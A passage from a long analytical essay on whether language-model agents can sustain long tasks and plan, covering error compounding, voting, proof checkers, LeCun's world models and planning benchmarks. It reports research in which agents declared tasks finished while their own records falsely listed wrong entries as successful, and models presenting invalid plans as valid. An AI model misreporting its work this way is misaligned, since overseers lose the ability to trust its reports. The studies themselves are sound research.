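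Miranda suggests fitting both formulas to real success rates at different lengths to see which fits better, but reports no data. Miranda thinks the useful comparison is between language models with and without a verifier, rather than between language models and the kind of system LeCun would prefer.

The measured repair rates for agents working without outside checks are far below 99%. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, on tests of customer service and tool use. The agent recovered from 19% of its faulty steps and corrected all its errors in only 14% of the runs that contained any. *MASIF* (2026) studied teams of agents, which corrected 20% of the catalogued local errors and worked around another 14%. Stronger models probably do better, but the measured rates are closest to the table's second row, where repair makes a modest difference at 100 steps and almost none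 at 1,000.

Errors are hard to repair partly because agents tend to notice them late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs back to where they first went wrong. In one collection, the error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run and took a median of 5.5 more steps to cause a visible symptom, with a maximum of 126. Of all the failures it studied, 42% began when an agent with adequate information made a wrong decision, which better record-keeping would not have prevented.

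### Voting on every step

Engineers can also reduce errors without improving the model, by having it attempt each step several times and taking the most common answer. With three independent attempts and an error rate of 1%, the majority is wrong only if at least two attempts are:

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 \approx 0.0003$$

The chance of completing 1,000 steps then rises from 0.004% to about 74%.

This calculation assumes that the attempts fail independently, and copies of one model often don't. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes agents that agree on the same wrong answer because they share training data and read the same prompt. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this as an occasional shared failure that makes all the voters more likely to be wrong at once. Suppose each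 attempt still has a 1% error rate, but a tenth of the errors are shared failures in which every copy gives the same wrong answer. Three votes then leave an error rate of 0.12% per step, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 29% instead of 74%. Adding voters can't raise it above 37%, because voting can't remove a mistake that every voter makes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves more generally that even an infinitely large committee of correlated voters keeps a minimum error rate.

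The best-known demonstration of voting is Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues' *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they made a fresh call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each call saw only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the resulting position for the next call to use.

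For every move, the system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded responses that were too long or badly formatted, since these tended to come from confused reasoning. If each sample has an error rate $e$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of getting all $s$ steps right with a required lead of $k$ votes is

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

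At an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly the rate observed for short responses, making a single attempt at each move would leave practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring an answer to lead by three votes raises the chance to 99.9%. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

So a system built from an unreliable language model can complete a million steps without error, and LeCun's argument can't be right about every such system. But the task was unusually favourable. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into single moves. Each move had one correct answer, which followed from a short description of the position, and a program could count votes by looking for exact matches. They also checked that failures were nearly independent. In two passes over 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both passes. Even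 so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

Little of this applies directly to a software migration. Ten competent engineers would design a database in ten different ways, several of them good, so a vote for the most common design would mean little. Meyerson and colleagues also show that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps given to each call, so the method depends on dividing the work into very small pieces. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way. Sinha and colleagues found that voting, given as many tokens as reasoning would have used, barely lengthened Gemma3 12B's runs on their running-total task. Voting selects the most common answer, so it can't help a model that usually gets a step wrong.

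### When a computer checks every step

Formal mathematics is the clearest case of long work in which errors don't compound. An AI agent writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step against the rules of logic. The lecture slides *From Chatbot to Proof Agent* describe the process as a search. The agent proposes a step, and if the checker rejects it, the agent tries another from the same position. If the step is valid, the checker returns what remains to be proved, and the proof is complete when nothing remains. In newer systems, the agent decides when to attempt a proof directly and when to break the problem into smaller ones.

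When a checker rejects a step, the agent loses only computing time. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and the model's suggestions are right only half the time. Without a checker, the chance of a correct proof would be around one in $10^{301}$. With a checker that catches every wrong suggestion immediately, the agent needs about 2,000 attempts, and the model's error rate affects how much computing the proof takes but not whether it is correct.

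The checker can verify that a step is valid but not that it is useful. An agent can take hundreds of valid steps toward a dead end, and avoiding that takes either a lot of search or some ability to judge which direction is promising. The checker also can't verify that the formal statement is the one the mathematician intended.

Most verifiers, including Bun's million test assertions, are weaker than a proof checker. The bottom row of the table above applies to an agent whose verifier catches 99 errors in 100 in time for the agent to repair them. *DIANOIA* (2026) ranks tasks by how well they can be checked. Short programming exercises with tests rank highest, and the many open-ended tasks for which a system has only its own weak signals of whether it is right rank lowest.

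### What remains where nothing checks the work

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that shows how current models handle errors that nothing has flagged. Agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up each entry. They declared 1,074 of these tasks finished, but in 393 of them (37%) the grid still contained a wrong entry that the agent's own record listed as successfully made.

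The researchers then took 319 unfinished grids that contained an error and handed each to GPT-5.5 and to Claude Sonnet 5. They measured how many of the next two or three entries still needing a correct value the new model got right. Left with the original record, it got 50%. When a note pointed out the mistake and supplied the correct value, it got 66%, compared with 51% for a note without any information. When the researchers instead altered the record to show the correct value as already entered, while the grid still held the wrong one, the figure fell to 44%. (Most runs used up their 24 permitted steps, so some of the missing entries may reflect lack of time.)

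A truthful report of an error therefore helped considerably but didn't guarantee a repair. The result for the altered record matters for long projects because an agent would work from one summary of its history after another. If a summary leaves out a mistake or describes it as fixed, the agent loses its best evidence that something is wrong.

A weaker version of LeCun's argument largely holds for work of this kind. Some errors go unnoticed, later work builds on them, and the chance of a sound result falls as the project gets longer. How quickly it falls depends on the number of consequential decisions and on how often someone or something catches a bad one, and both vary enormously between projects. This is a reason to expect AI systems to become reliable at long, hard-to-check projects later than at software with good tests, but not a reason to conclude that no system built on a language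 model will ever manage such projects.

LeCun does not seem to have answered the point about repair directly, and his recent criticism has a different emphasis. In a debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, reported by The Decoder, he mainly objected that a model of discrete tokens can't represent the endless range of things that might happen next in the physical world. He made a similar argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese account of a Korea Herald report. He said that token prediction does very well at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but that most real-world information is much harder to predict than language.

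Programming and mathematics also have the best verifiers, so AI systems' success in them could be due to either predictability or easy checking. Work that is hard to predict but easy to check can help tell these explanations apart. Breaking into an unfamiliar computer network, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's test, is arguably such work. That result favours the checking explanation, although LeCun could reasonably answer that a network is still far more predictable than a kitchen.

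The redesign he has in mind uses energy-based models, which score a whole answer instead of building it token by token. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that such a model doesn't commit to each token in turn, so it has no token-by-token errors to compound. However, turning its scores into probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer, which is intractable. Judging the whole at once could be an advantage for a proof or a written plan. In a project where each result arrives only after an action, an energy-based agent would still have to act one step at a time, and its mistakes could accumulate as any other agent's could. It would be more dependable only if it were better at predicting which actions would turn out badly.

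## Whether planning requires search through a world model

LeCun's second argument is about that ability to predict. It would apply even to an agent that carried out every step perfectly, because such an agent can still choose steps that lead nowhere. He gave a full version of it to the Google executive James Manyika in a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). In outline:

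1. Planning is search. The planner compares sequences of actions by their predicted outcomes and picks one that reaches the goal.
2. Predicting those outcomes takes a world model.
3. A language model only emits one token after another. It doesn't predict the results of actions or search among them.
4. A language model on its own therefore can't plan.

LeCun makes an exception for systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He no longer counts these as pure language models, and he calls their method a "very primitive form" of search. He thinks a good planner should search among abstract states of the world rather than strings of words. Without such a planner, he argues, developers have to train a model for every situation it may encounter, whereas people can plan in situations they have never faced.

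Premise 2 is the least controversial. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads to try out alternatives before acting. Five years later, Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. The first and third are easier to doubt. A network might learn in training which actions tend to turn out well and later choose them without comparing any futures. And "emits tokens" describes only a language model's output, not what the network computes before each token.

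### Planning by predicting abstract states

LeCun's proposed system can be followed through one of the tests that he and his colleagues use, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The system gets one camera image of the robot where it is now and another of the robot where it should end up. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each image into a list of numbers, called an abstract state. The planner then proposes many sequences of actions. For each one, a second network, the predictor, estimates the state after the first action, then uses that estimate to predict the state after the second, and so on to the end of the sequence. The planner scores each sequence by how close its last predicted state comes to the goal:

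$$\hat z_{t+1} = F(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad \text{choose } a_0,\dots,a_{H-1} \text{ to minimise } \lVert \hat z_H - g \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat z_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ steps, $a_t$ is an action, $F$ is the predictor, $g$ is the encoded goal and $H$ is the length of the plan. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

This loop has a version of the problem that LeCun attributes to language models. Each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate over a long plan. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *H-JEPA*, a paper from New York University, LeCun's company AMI Labs and others. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three choices at each of 16 steps, there are about 43 million sequences to compare.

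LeCun's answer is to put coarse plans above fine ones. If the 16 steps fall into four stages of four, and each stage also offers three broad choices, there are 81 coarse plans and then 81 fine plans for each stage, or 405 in all. In H-JEPA, the top level plans toward the final goal in long strides, and the first state it predicts becomes the subgoal for the level below. The lowest level produces the movements. One prediction at that level covers five steps of the simulation, and one at the third level covers 20, so a route of 82 steps takes about 16 predictions at the bottom and four at the top. (The robot's movements are continuous, so the planner improves a limited number of candidates by gradient descent instead of listing every sequence.)

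The "JEPA" in the name stands for joint embedding predictive architecture, LeCun's method for training the encoder and predictor together. The system watches a stretch of video, with a record of the actions taken, and learns to predict the abstract state of a later frame. It doesn't have to reproduce the frame's pixels, so it can leave out whatever it can't predict. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) justifies the approach on the grounds that much of what cameras and other sensors record is unpredictable. LeCun compares the approach to the ideal gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature without using the positions of individual molecules.

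But an encoder trained to keep only what is predictable could give every image the same code, which would make prediction perfect but useless. To prevent this, developers add a term to the training that forces the codes to spread out. Even then, the encoder may keep the wrong information. When Zhang and colleagues trained on videos of real robots in many different rooms, the encoder recorded the room, which hardly changes during a clip, and dropped the moving arm. Planning failed completely until they also trained the system to infer which action led from one state to the next.

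### How far these planners reach

The table gives H-JEPA's success rates on 50 tasks in each of four simulations, averaged over three training runs. The lengths are in simulation steps.

| Task | Length | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a dot through four rooms | 75 | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Walk a four-legged robot through a maze | 82 on average | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
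| Push a T-shaped block into place | 75 | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |
| Pick up a cube and place it | 20 | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |

Adding a second level helped on all four tasks, and adding a third helped on three. The third level did not help with pushing the block, probably because the recorded episodes were too short to supply enough training data for the higher levels. In the maze, the three-level planner used less computing than the single-level planner. In both navigation tasks, the higher levels learned to keep the robot's location and discard fast-changing detail, such as the position of its legs.

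In the maze, the extra level helped only when the training data included examples of purposeful walking. When trained only on recordings of random exploration, the two-level planner succeeded 11% of the time and the one-level planner 18%. LeCun argues that world models let a system handle situations it wasn't trained for, but here the extra level needed such examples. Better evidence for his claim comes from Zhang, Terver and colleagues' earlier *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026), in which a second level raised success in mazes with unfamiliar layouts from 44% to 83%. The paper also reports that a real robot arm, given a single picture of the goal, went from never completing a pick-and-place task to completing it 70% of the time.

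Other groups have improved the same kind of planner. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA with only about 17 million parameters. Its success rate averaged 93.5% across ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9% for an earlier model. In most of those tasks the goal was 25 steps away. When Fu and colleagues moved the goal to 100 steps away on four of the tasks, the new model succeeded 46.2% of the time and the earlier one 10.9%.

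These results show that planning through a learned world model works and that coarse plans extend its range, but they fall far short of the projects discussed in the timelines debate. H-JEPA's plans for real-robot video covered 36 actions at five per second, or about seven seconds, and the researchers scored them against recordings without running them on a robot. The goals were also given as pictures, and a company that wants its software migrated can't supply a picture of the finished state. Zhang and colleagues list goals stated in words as future work. Comparing these plans with a language model's 40-hour time horizon would be unfair to both approaches, because the robots face a kind of problem that METR's software tasks don't contain.

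### Whether next-token training teaches a model to look ahead

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a more precise reason to doubt that language models can plan. Ordinary training scores a model on each token separately and always shows it the correct preceding tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan devised a puzzle for which this training teaches a model the wrong strategy.

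In one planning task, a star-shaped map has five arms leading out from the centre, each with four places in a row. The model gets a shuffled list of the connections and the name of the place at the end of one arm, and must write the route there from the centre. The first step is difficult because all five arms look the same from the centre, and the way to tell which is right is to trace the connections back from the destination. Each later step is trivial because only one connection leads onward.

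During training, the model is always given the correct first place before it has to predict the second. It can therefore guess the first place and get the last three right by looking up one connection at a time. It predicts 80% of the tokens correctly this way, but when it has to write the whole route itself, it ends up on the right arm only one time in five. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that the models they trained learned this shortcut and performed at about the level of chance. Once a model can get most of the route right by lookup, training does little to teach it to choose the first place, which is the only choice that requires lookahead.

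They also found that the models solved the puzzle when trained to write the route backward from the destination, because every step is then a simple lookup. Training a model to predict several tokens at once, without seeing the correct earlier ones, helped in some cases. Developers have since used a mild form of this idea on large models. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, to predict one token beyond the next.

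Later changes to training matter more. Reinforcement learning scores the whole answer, so a route that starts down the wrong arm gets no credit for the easy steps that follow. A model that writes out its reasoning can also trace the route back from the goal before giving it in order, which turns the hard choice into a series of easy ones. The 2024 result still explains well how a model can predict tokens accurately without learning to plan, but it doesn't show that models trained by today's methods have this fault.

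### Short-sighted first steps

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, whose strict definition of planning requires a system to evaluate future outcomes, tested agents for the same fault. In most of its tasks, an agent had to answer a question by following links in a database of facts, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The researchers gave the agent a part of the database that always contained a route to the answer, so any failure came from the agent's choices. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

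Some questions contained traps, meaning first moves that looked best at the time but led away from the answer. An agent that chose one step at a time took the trap 55.6% of the time. An agent that kept several partial routes and ranked them by how good each step looked took it 71.9% of the time. The paper's method, FLARE, simulates routes up to three steps ahead, has a language model compare where they lead, and uses the result to choose only the next move. It took the trap 17.8% of the time and recovered from 29.7% of first errors, compared with 5.4% for the step-by-step agent.

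The first move accounted for most of the difference. When the researchers forced every agent to make the right first move, all the strategies did equally well, and when they forced the wrong one, all failed. On the hardest set of questions, the average score across models and agent designs rose from 59.8% to 71.8% with FLARE.

These experiments support the first premise of LeCun's argument but weaken the third. FLARE's foresight came from the same language models that had fallen into the traps, once a scaffold made them consider where each move led before choosing one. LeCun could reply that a model with this scaffold is no longer a pure language model, but then the limitation applies to one way of using the model, not to every product built on it.

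The paper also proves that step-by-step choice can be arbitrarily bad. For any rule that scores one action above another, it is possible to construct a world in which the preferred action leads nowhere and the other leads to an arbitrarily large reward. The proof is correct, but it allows for scores that carry no information about the future. If training has taught a model to score actions by what they eventually lead to, taking the best-scored action each time is a sound policy. Lookahead also has a worst case, since a planner that looks only three steps ahead will miss a harmful consequence that first appears at the fourth.

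How much foresight training can supply is therefore an empirical question, and one of the paper's results is relevant. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a step-by-step agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without external search. The paper describes this agent as having partial lookahead. None of the four models in the main experiments had this kind of training, but nearly all agents of late 2026 have had it, so the models' short-sightedness is weak evidence about those agents.

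### Planning inside a language model

In the debate The Decoder reported, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind challenged the third premise. He compared token prediction to evolution, in which the simple rule of maximising offspring has produced enormous complexity. A network trained only to predict the next token may likewise develop internal mechanisms for working out what should come much later.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a small example of planning when they examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible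 line around that word. The model had therefore chosen a word in advance and written the line to lead up to it, which a system that considered only the next word couldn't do. However, the plan covered only a few words and didn't require the model to predict any consequences in the world.

This ability may have grown further. In September 2026, researchers estimated that GPT-6 Astra could probably solve half of the problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, based on its answers to 37 sets of problems without any written reasoning. For GPT-5.5, the equivalent was problems that take a person about three minutes.

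The new estimate is uncertain because the collection had too few hard problems to find Astra's limit. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets. A direct fit gave two and a half hours, which the researchers lowered to about 19 minutes by adding ten imaginary sets of much longer problems and assuming that the model would fail them all. If it would solve some of them, the true figure is higher.

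The results on individual problem sets are more informative about the planning dispute than the average. In the Tower of London, a psychological test of rearranging balls on pegs in as few moves as possible, Astra solved 70% of the problems, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. On chess puzzles, it solved 78%, compared with 34%. But it succeeded half the time at a problem length of only about 17 seconds for the Tower of London and just over a minute for chess. Without writing anything down, the model is much better at recalling and combining what it knows than at working through sequences of moves.

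Two further results suggest that Astra is doing real computation. It made no errors on a task that required following a chain of up to ten links, which is close to what the star-shaped map requires. When the researchers added 500 meaningless counting tokens to each competition maths problem, the model's accuracy rose from 77% to about 89%. Those tokens gave the network more room to compute but no place to write out its reasoning, so the extra work must have happened inside the network.

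### Written reasoning as search

In practice, agents do write out their reasoning, and reasoning models often propose an approach, follow it, and go back to try another when they find it fails. LeCun's criterion for search is one component that proposes candidates and another that evaluates them. A model that proposes and evaluates in one chain of thought meets that criterion, even though a single network does both and the search is a stream of tokens. This is still search, but it is inefficient because the model has to write out each branch and may abandon a good one too early. LeCun's "very primitive" seems a fair description of some of it.

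Backtracking shows foresight only if it happens before the model acts. A model has planned if it considers deleting a file, foresees in its reasoning that another program needs it, and decides against it. Restoring the file after deleting it is only recovery. In software, recovery is often good enough, since an agent can work on a copy and undo almost anything. Brown University quotes LeCun as warning that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous", a warning that matters most when nobody can undo the action.

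A language model can also serve as the world model itself. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses one to predict how proposed AI experiments will turn out. The model reads records of real experiments and predicts which new proposals will do best. The system then runs the few top-rated proposals and gives the model their results. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains an agent to write down what it expects to happen before it acts. In one example, the agent predicts that a web search will answer its question, plans a follow-up search in case the results are ambiguous, and puts its confidence at about 90%. Such predictions may not be accurate, but both systems take a state and an imagined action and produce an expected result, which is how LeCun defines a world model, although he wants the predictions made in abstract states rather than in words.

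### Ability or efficiency

LeCun argues both that language models can't do some things and that they do others wastefully. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes a strong form of the first claim to him, that such models lack world models in principle, and describes the question as contested. This claim is now hard to defend if it covers every system built on a language model. Models choose words in advance, solve short planning puzzles without writing out intermediate steps, and avoid traps when they can consider where a move leads. The claim is more plausible for a single network answering immediately, though the evidence from Astra suggests that this limit is changing.

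The efficiency claim is stronger. LeCun said in Seoul, according to IT之家, that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has yet built a car that drives itself everywhere. He told Brown that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text, and has learned from it how objects move and fall. These comparisons are about how much experience a system needs before it can predict the physical world, so they aren't refuted by evidence that a language model plans well in software.

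It is less clear that world models make planning itself more efficient. H-JEPA's comparisons are all with other world models, so they don't show how much computation a language-model agent would need for the same task. H-JEPA's search also takes a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), each level starts with between 25 and 800 candidate sequences and refines them up to 90 times. *WARP-JEPA* replaces the refinement with a single pass by a trained network, which proposes several plans for the system to choose from. Fu and colleagues likewise sped up planning 32-fold, partly by training their model to propose good actions from the start. Both methods generate candidates and select among them, which LeCun calls primitive when a language model does it, although here the selection is among abstract states. FLARE also depends on good proposals. Without a language model to narrow down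 the moves worth exploring, it needed 61,000 tokens to match the accuracy it otherwise reached with 21,000.

If the disagreement is mainly about efficiency, it affects forecasts through cost. A company might pay for an agent to explore a hundred ways of restructuring a program, testing each on a copy, because computing is cheap compared with a month of an engineer's time. It can't test a price change or a product recall this way, because the agent gets only one attempt and the outcome depends on how well it predicted what customers would do.

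## Results on formal planning problems and unfamiliar puzzles

Classical planning problems test whether a model can foresee the consequences of its actions when it gets only one attempt. The model must write a complete plan in advance, and a program then checks whether the plan would work. Until late 2024, language models did badly at this even when the problems involved only a handful of objects, and their failures became some of the best-known evidence that they can't plan. Results have since improved so much that the older figures, which people still quote, no longer describe current models.

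### A planning problem with three blocks

In Blocksworld, the most widely used of these problems, a hand moves lettered blocks around a table. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. The hand can hold only one block and can't take a block with another on top. Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

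Completing either half of the goal first gets in the way of the other. A planner that starts by putting A on B has to take A off again before it can move B. One that starts by putting B on C leaves A trapped under both blocks. The shortest plan clears C away and builds from the bottom up: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B.

Formally, a state $s$ is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action $a$ has preconditions, $\text{pre}(a)$, and effects, which are the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. If the preconditions hold, the action produces the new state

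$$s' = \big(s \setminus \text{del}(a)\big) \cup \text{add}(a) \qquad \text{where } \text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$$

Unstacking block C from block A requires that the hand is empty, C is on A, and nothing is on C. The action deletes those three facts and adds that the hand holds C and nothing is on A. A program checks a plan by applying its actions in order, which takes one short calculation per action and no judgment. It rejects the plan if an action's preconditions don't hold when the action is applied, or if the final state lacks part of the goal.

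Finding a plan is usually hard because there are so many possible sequences of actions. But Blocksworld has a shortcut: put every block on the table, then build the towers from the bottom up. This plan may be longer than necessary, but it always works. So a model that fails at Blocksworld has failed to carry out a simple recipe, though one that succeeds may only have followed that recipe.

### Kambhampati's renaming test

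Subbarao Kambhampati argues that language models retrieve text that looks like a plan rather than working out what the actions would do. The web is full of plans, including solutions to block puzzles, so a model can piece together a plausible one from its training data. A system that tracks each action's preconditions and effects should do equally well whatever the actions are called. Kambhampati concludes that if renaming the actions ruins a model's performance, the model was relying on the original names.

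Valmeekam, Marquez, Kambhampati and colleagues (2023) built this test into a benchmark called PlanBench. In its Mystery version of Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "stack" becomes "overcome", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) explains that the rules stay the same, so every valid plan for one version translates directly into a valid plan for the other. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and less than 5% of the renamed ones.

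*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reports results from the same test on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. On ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which needed at least 20 steps, its success rate dropped to about 24%. It also recognised only 27% of impossible problems as impossible, and for most of the others it wrote a full plan that couldn't work.

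GPT-4's near-total failure on renamed problems is good evidence that it depended on familiar words. But o1 solved half of the renamed problems, which a system that only matched words couldn't have done, so its result is evidence of partial dependence at most. People would also find a puzzle about attacking and harmony harder than one about blocks, but that wouldn't mean they can't plan.

### Frontier models against classical planners

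PlanBench has since become too easy to show much about the best models, because its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 newly generated, much harder problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. The models had no tools. Each received the formal rules, the problem, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per problem.

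The researchers also made a version of every problem with all the names replaced by random strings. This is harsher than the Mystery version because the new names aren't words. The table shows how many problems each system solved, using results from a later revision that added newer models.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
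| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Changing every name in the problems reduced GPT-4.1's score to zero and GPT-5's by about a quarter, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems. In its written reasoning, Gemini regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. But it lost seven problems in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognised, about 7% and 5% of its original scores. If its performance had depended on recalling familiar puzzles, its score should have fallen much more in the unrecognised domains.

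Results varied widely by domain, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where the same pattern of actions works repeatedly, compared with 30 for the classical planner Scorpion Maidu. Gemini also led 34 to 29 in Blocksworld, but this is weak evidence of foresight because it often used the recipe of putting every block on the table. Sokoban is a better test because a box pushed into a corner can never come out, and Scorpion Maidu led 22 to 15. But Gemini won 25 to 21 in Floortile, where a careless move can also make the goal unreachable because robots can't cross tiles they have already painted.

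Kambhampati's argument about retrieval therefore no longer describes the best models, although it described GPT-4 well. His concern about guarantees still applies. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nearly a third of the problems, and a language model can present an invalid plan as valid, whereas a sound classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan. The models also needed far more computation than the planners, which often took seconds on one processor core. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they say classical planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest one.

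Newer models have uneven results on other kinds of planning. *MindTopo* (September 2026) tests models on puzzles about spatial structure, including planning tasks that require the model to act, not just answer a question. People succeeded on almost all of the easy planning tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 82% of them, but on only 18% of the hard ones. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests whether an agent can find and combine the right tools from a very large collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%, while most of the other models scored below 60%. A model can thus match specialised planners when given complete rules and still fail often when it has to work out the layout of a space or search for its tools.

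### Letting a verifier decide

Kambhampati's remedy, LLM-Modulo, uses programs outside the language model, called verifiers, to check each plan the model proposes for problems such as unmet preconditions, missed goals or broken deadlines. If a verifier rejects the plan, the reasons are added to the next prompt and the model tries again. The system outputs a plan only when every verifier has accepted it, so the plan's validity depends on the verifiers. The language model's quality affects how often the system finds a plan.

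Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, tested a version of this on PlanBench with up to five rounds of correction. Their verifier translated each error into ordinary language. It also inferred which goal the plan seemed to be aimed at and flagged a wrong goal to the model.

| Model | Ordinary Blocksworld, alone | With feedback | Renamed, alone | With feedback |
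|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 69.5% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% | 83.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% | 100% | 43.3% | 65.5% |

Feedback helped most where the model was already right some of the time. Where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 never succeeded alone, a verifier could do little except reject their plans. The size of the gains is uncertain. A second comparison in the same paper puts GPT-4o's starting score on ordinary Blocksworld at 53.3%, which would reduce its improvement from 34 points to 16. The explanations may also matter less than the extra attempts. If GPT-4o had a 35.5% chance of solving each problem, five independent attempts with a program picking out a valid plan would solve 89% of them, well above what it achieved with feedback.

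*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to household robots in simulation. The system keeps a graph of rooms, objects and the robot's own state, and predicts the effect of each action in a proposed plan before the robot moves. For many errors, the error itself determines the fix, and the system makes it without calling the language model. For example, if the robot is about to grasp a cup that it isn't near, the system inserts a step to go there. Only errors that require an understanding of the task go back to the model. With Qwen3-8B, success rose from 41.2% to 91.8% on single tasks and from 19.9% to 92.6% on instructions that combined several tasks.

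These figures are weak evidence about frontier models, because Qwen3-8B is small and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were old by 2026. A stronger model leaves fewer errors for a verifier to catch, as DeepSeek-R1's score on ordinary Blocksworld illustrates. The better argument for verifiers is that they expose errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, which would be useful even if a model planned correctly 99% of the time.

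The remedy works only if someone can write down the rules. GAVEL's robot has nine basic actions, each with known preconditions and effects, but a company reorganising its sales department has no such list. Like a proof checker, a verifier also takes the formal goal as given. GAVEL uses a separate small model to turn the instruction into a goal, so every later check could miss an error made at that stage.

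### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Apple researchers published the most widely discussed skeptical result on these puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They argued that ordinary maths benchmarks test reasoning poorly because models may have seen the answers. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually: Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a checker-jumping game, and a river-crossing problem. A simulator checked every move. They compared reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on, with the equivalent models that answered directly.

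"The Illusion of Thinking" reported different results at three levels of puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On moderately hard puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond some level of difficulty, which varied by puzzle and model, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The reasoning models used more tokens as the puzzles got harder, then fewer as they neared that level, although they were still well below their token limit. On Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same number of disks even when they were given the algorithm.

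Gary Marcus asked in the title of an essay whether the paper was "a knockout blow for LLMs". The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came within days from Alex Lawsen, who had written it with Claude and listed the model as an author. It made three objections:

- The Tower of Hanoi test required models to list every move, and long solutions ran into limits on output. Some models wrote that the pattern continued and that they would stop there to save space.
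- The river-crossing problems with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, so the test marked models wrong for failing to do something impossible.
- When asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

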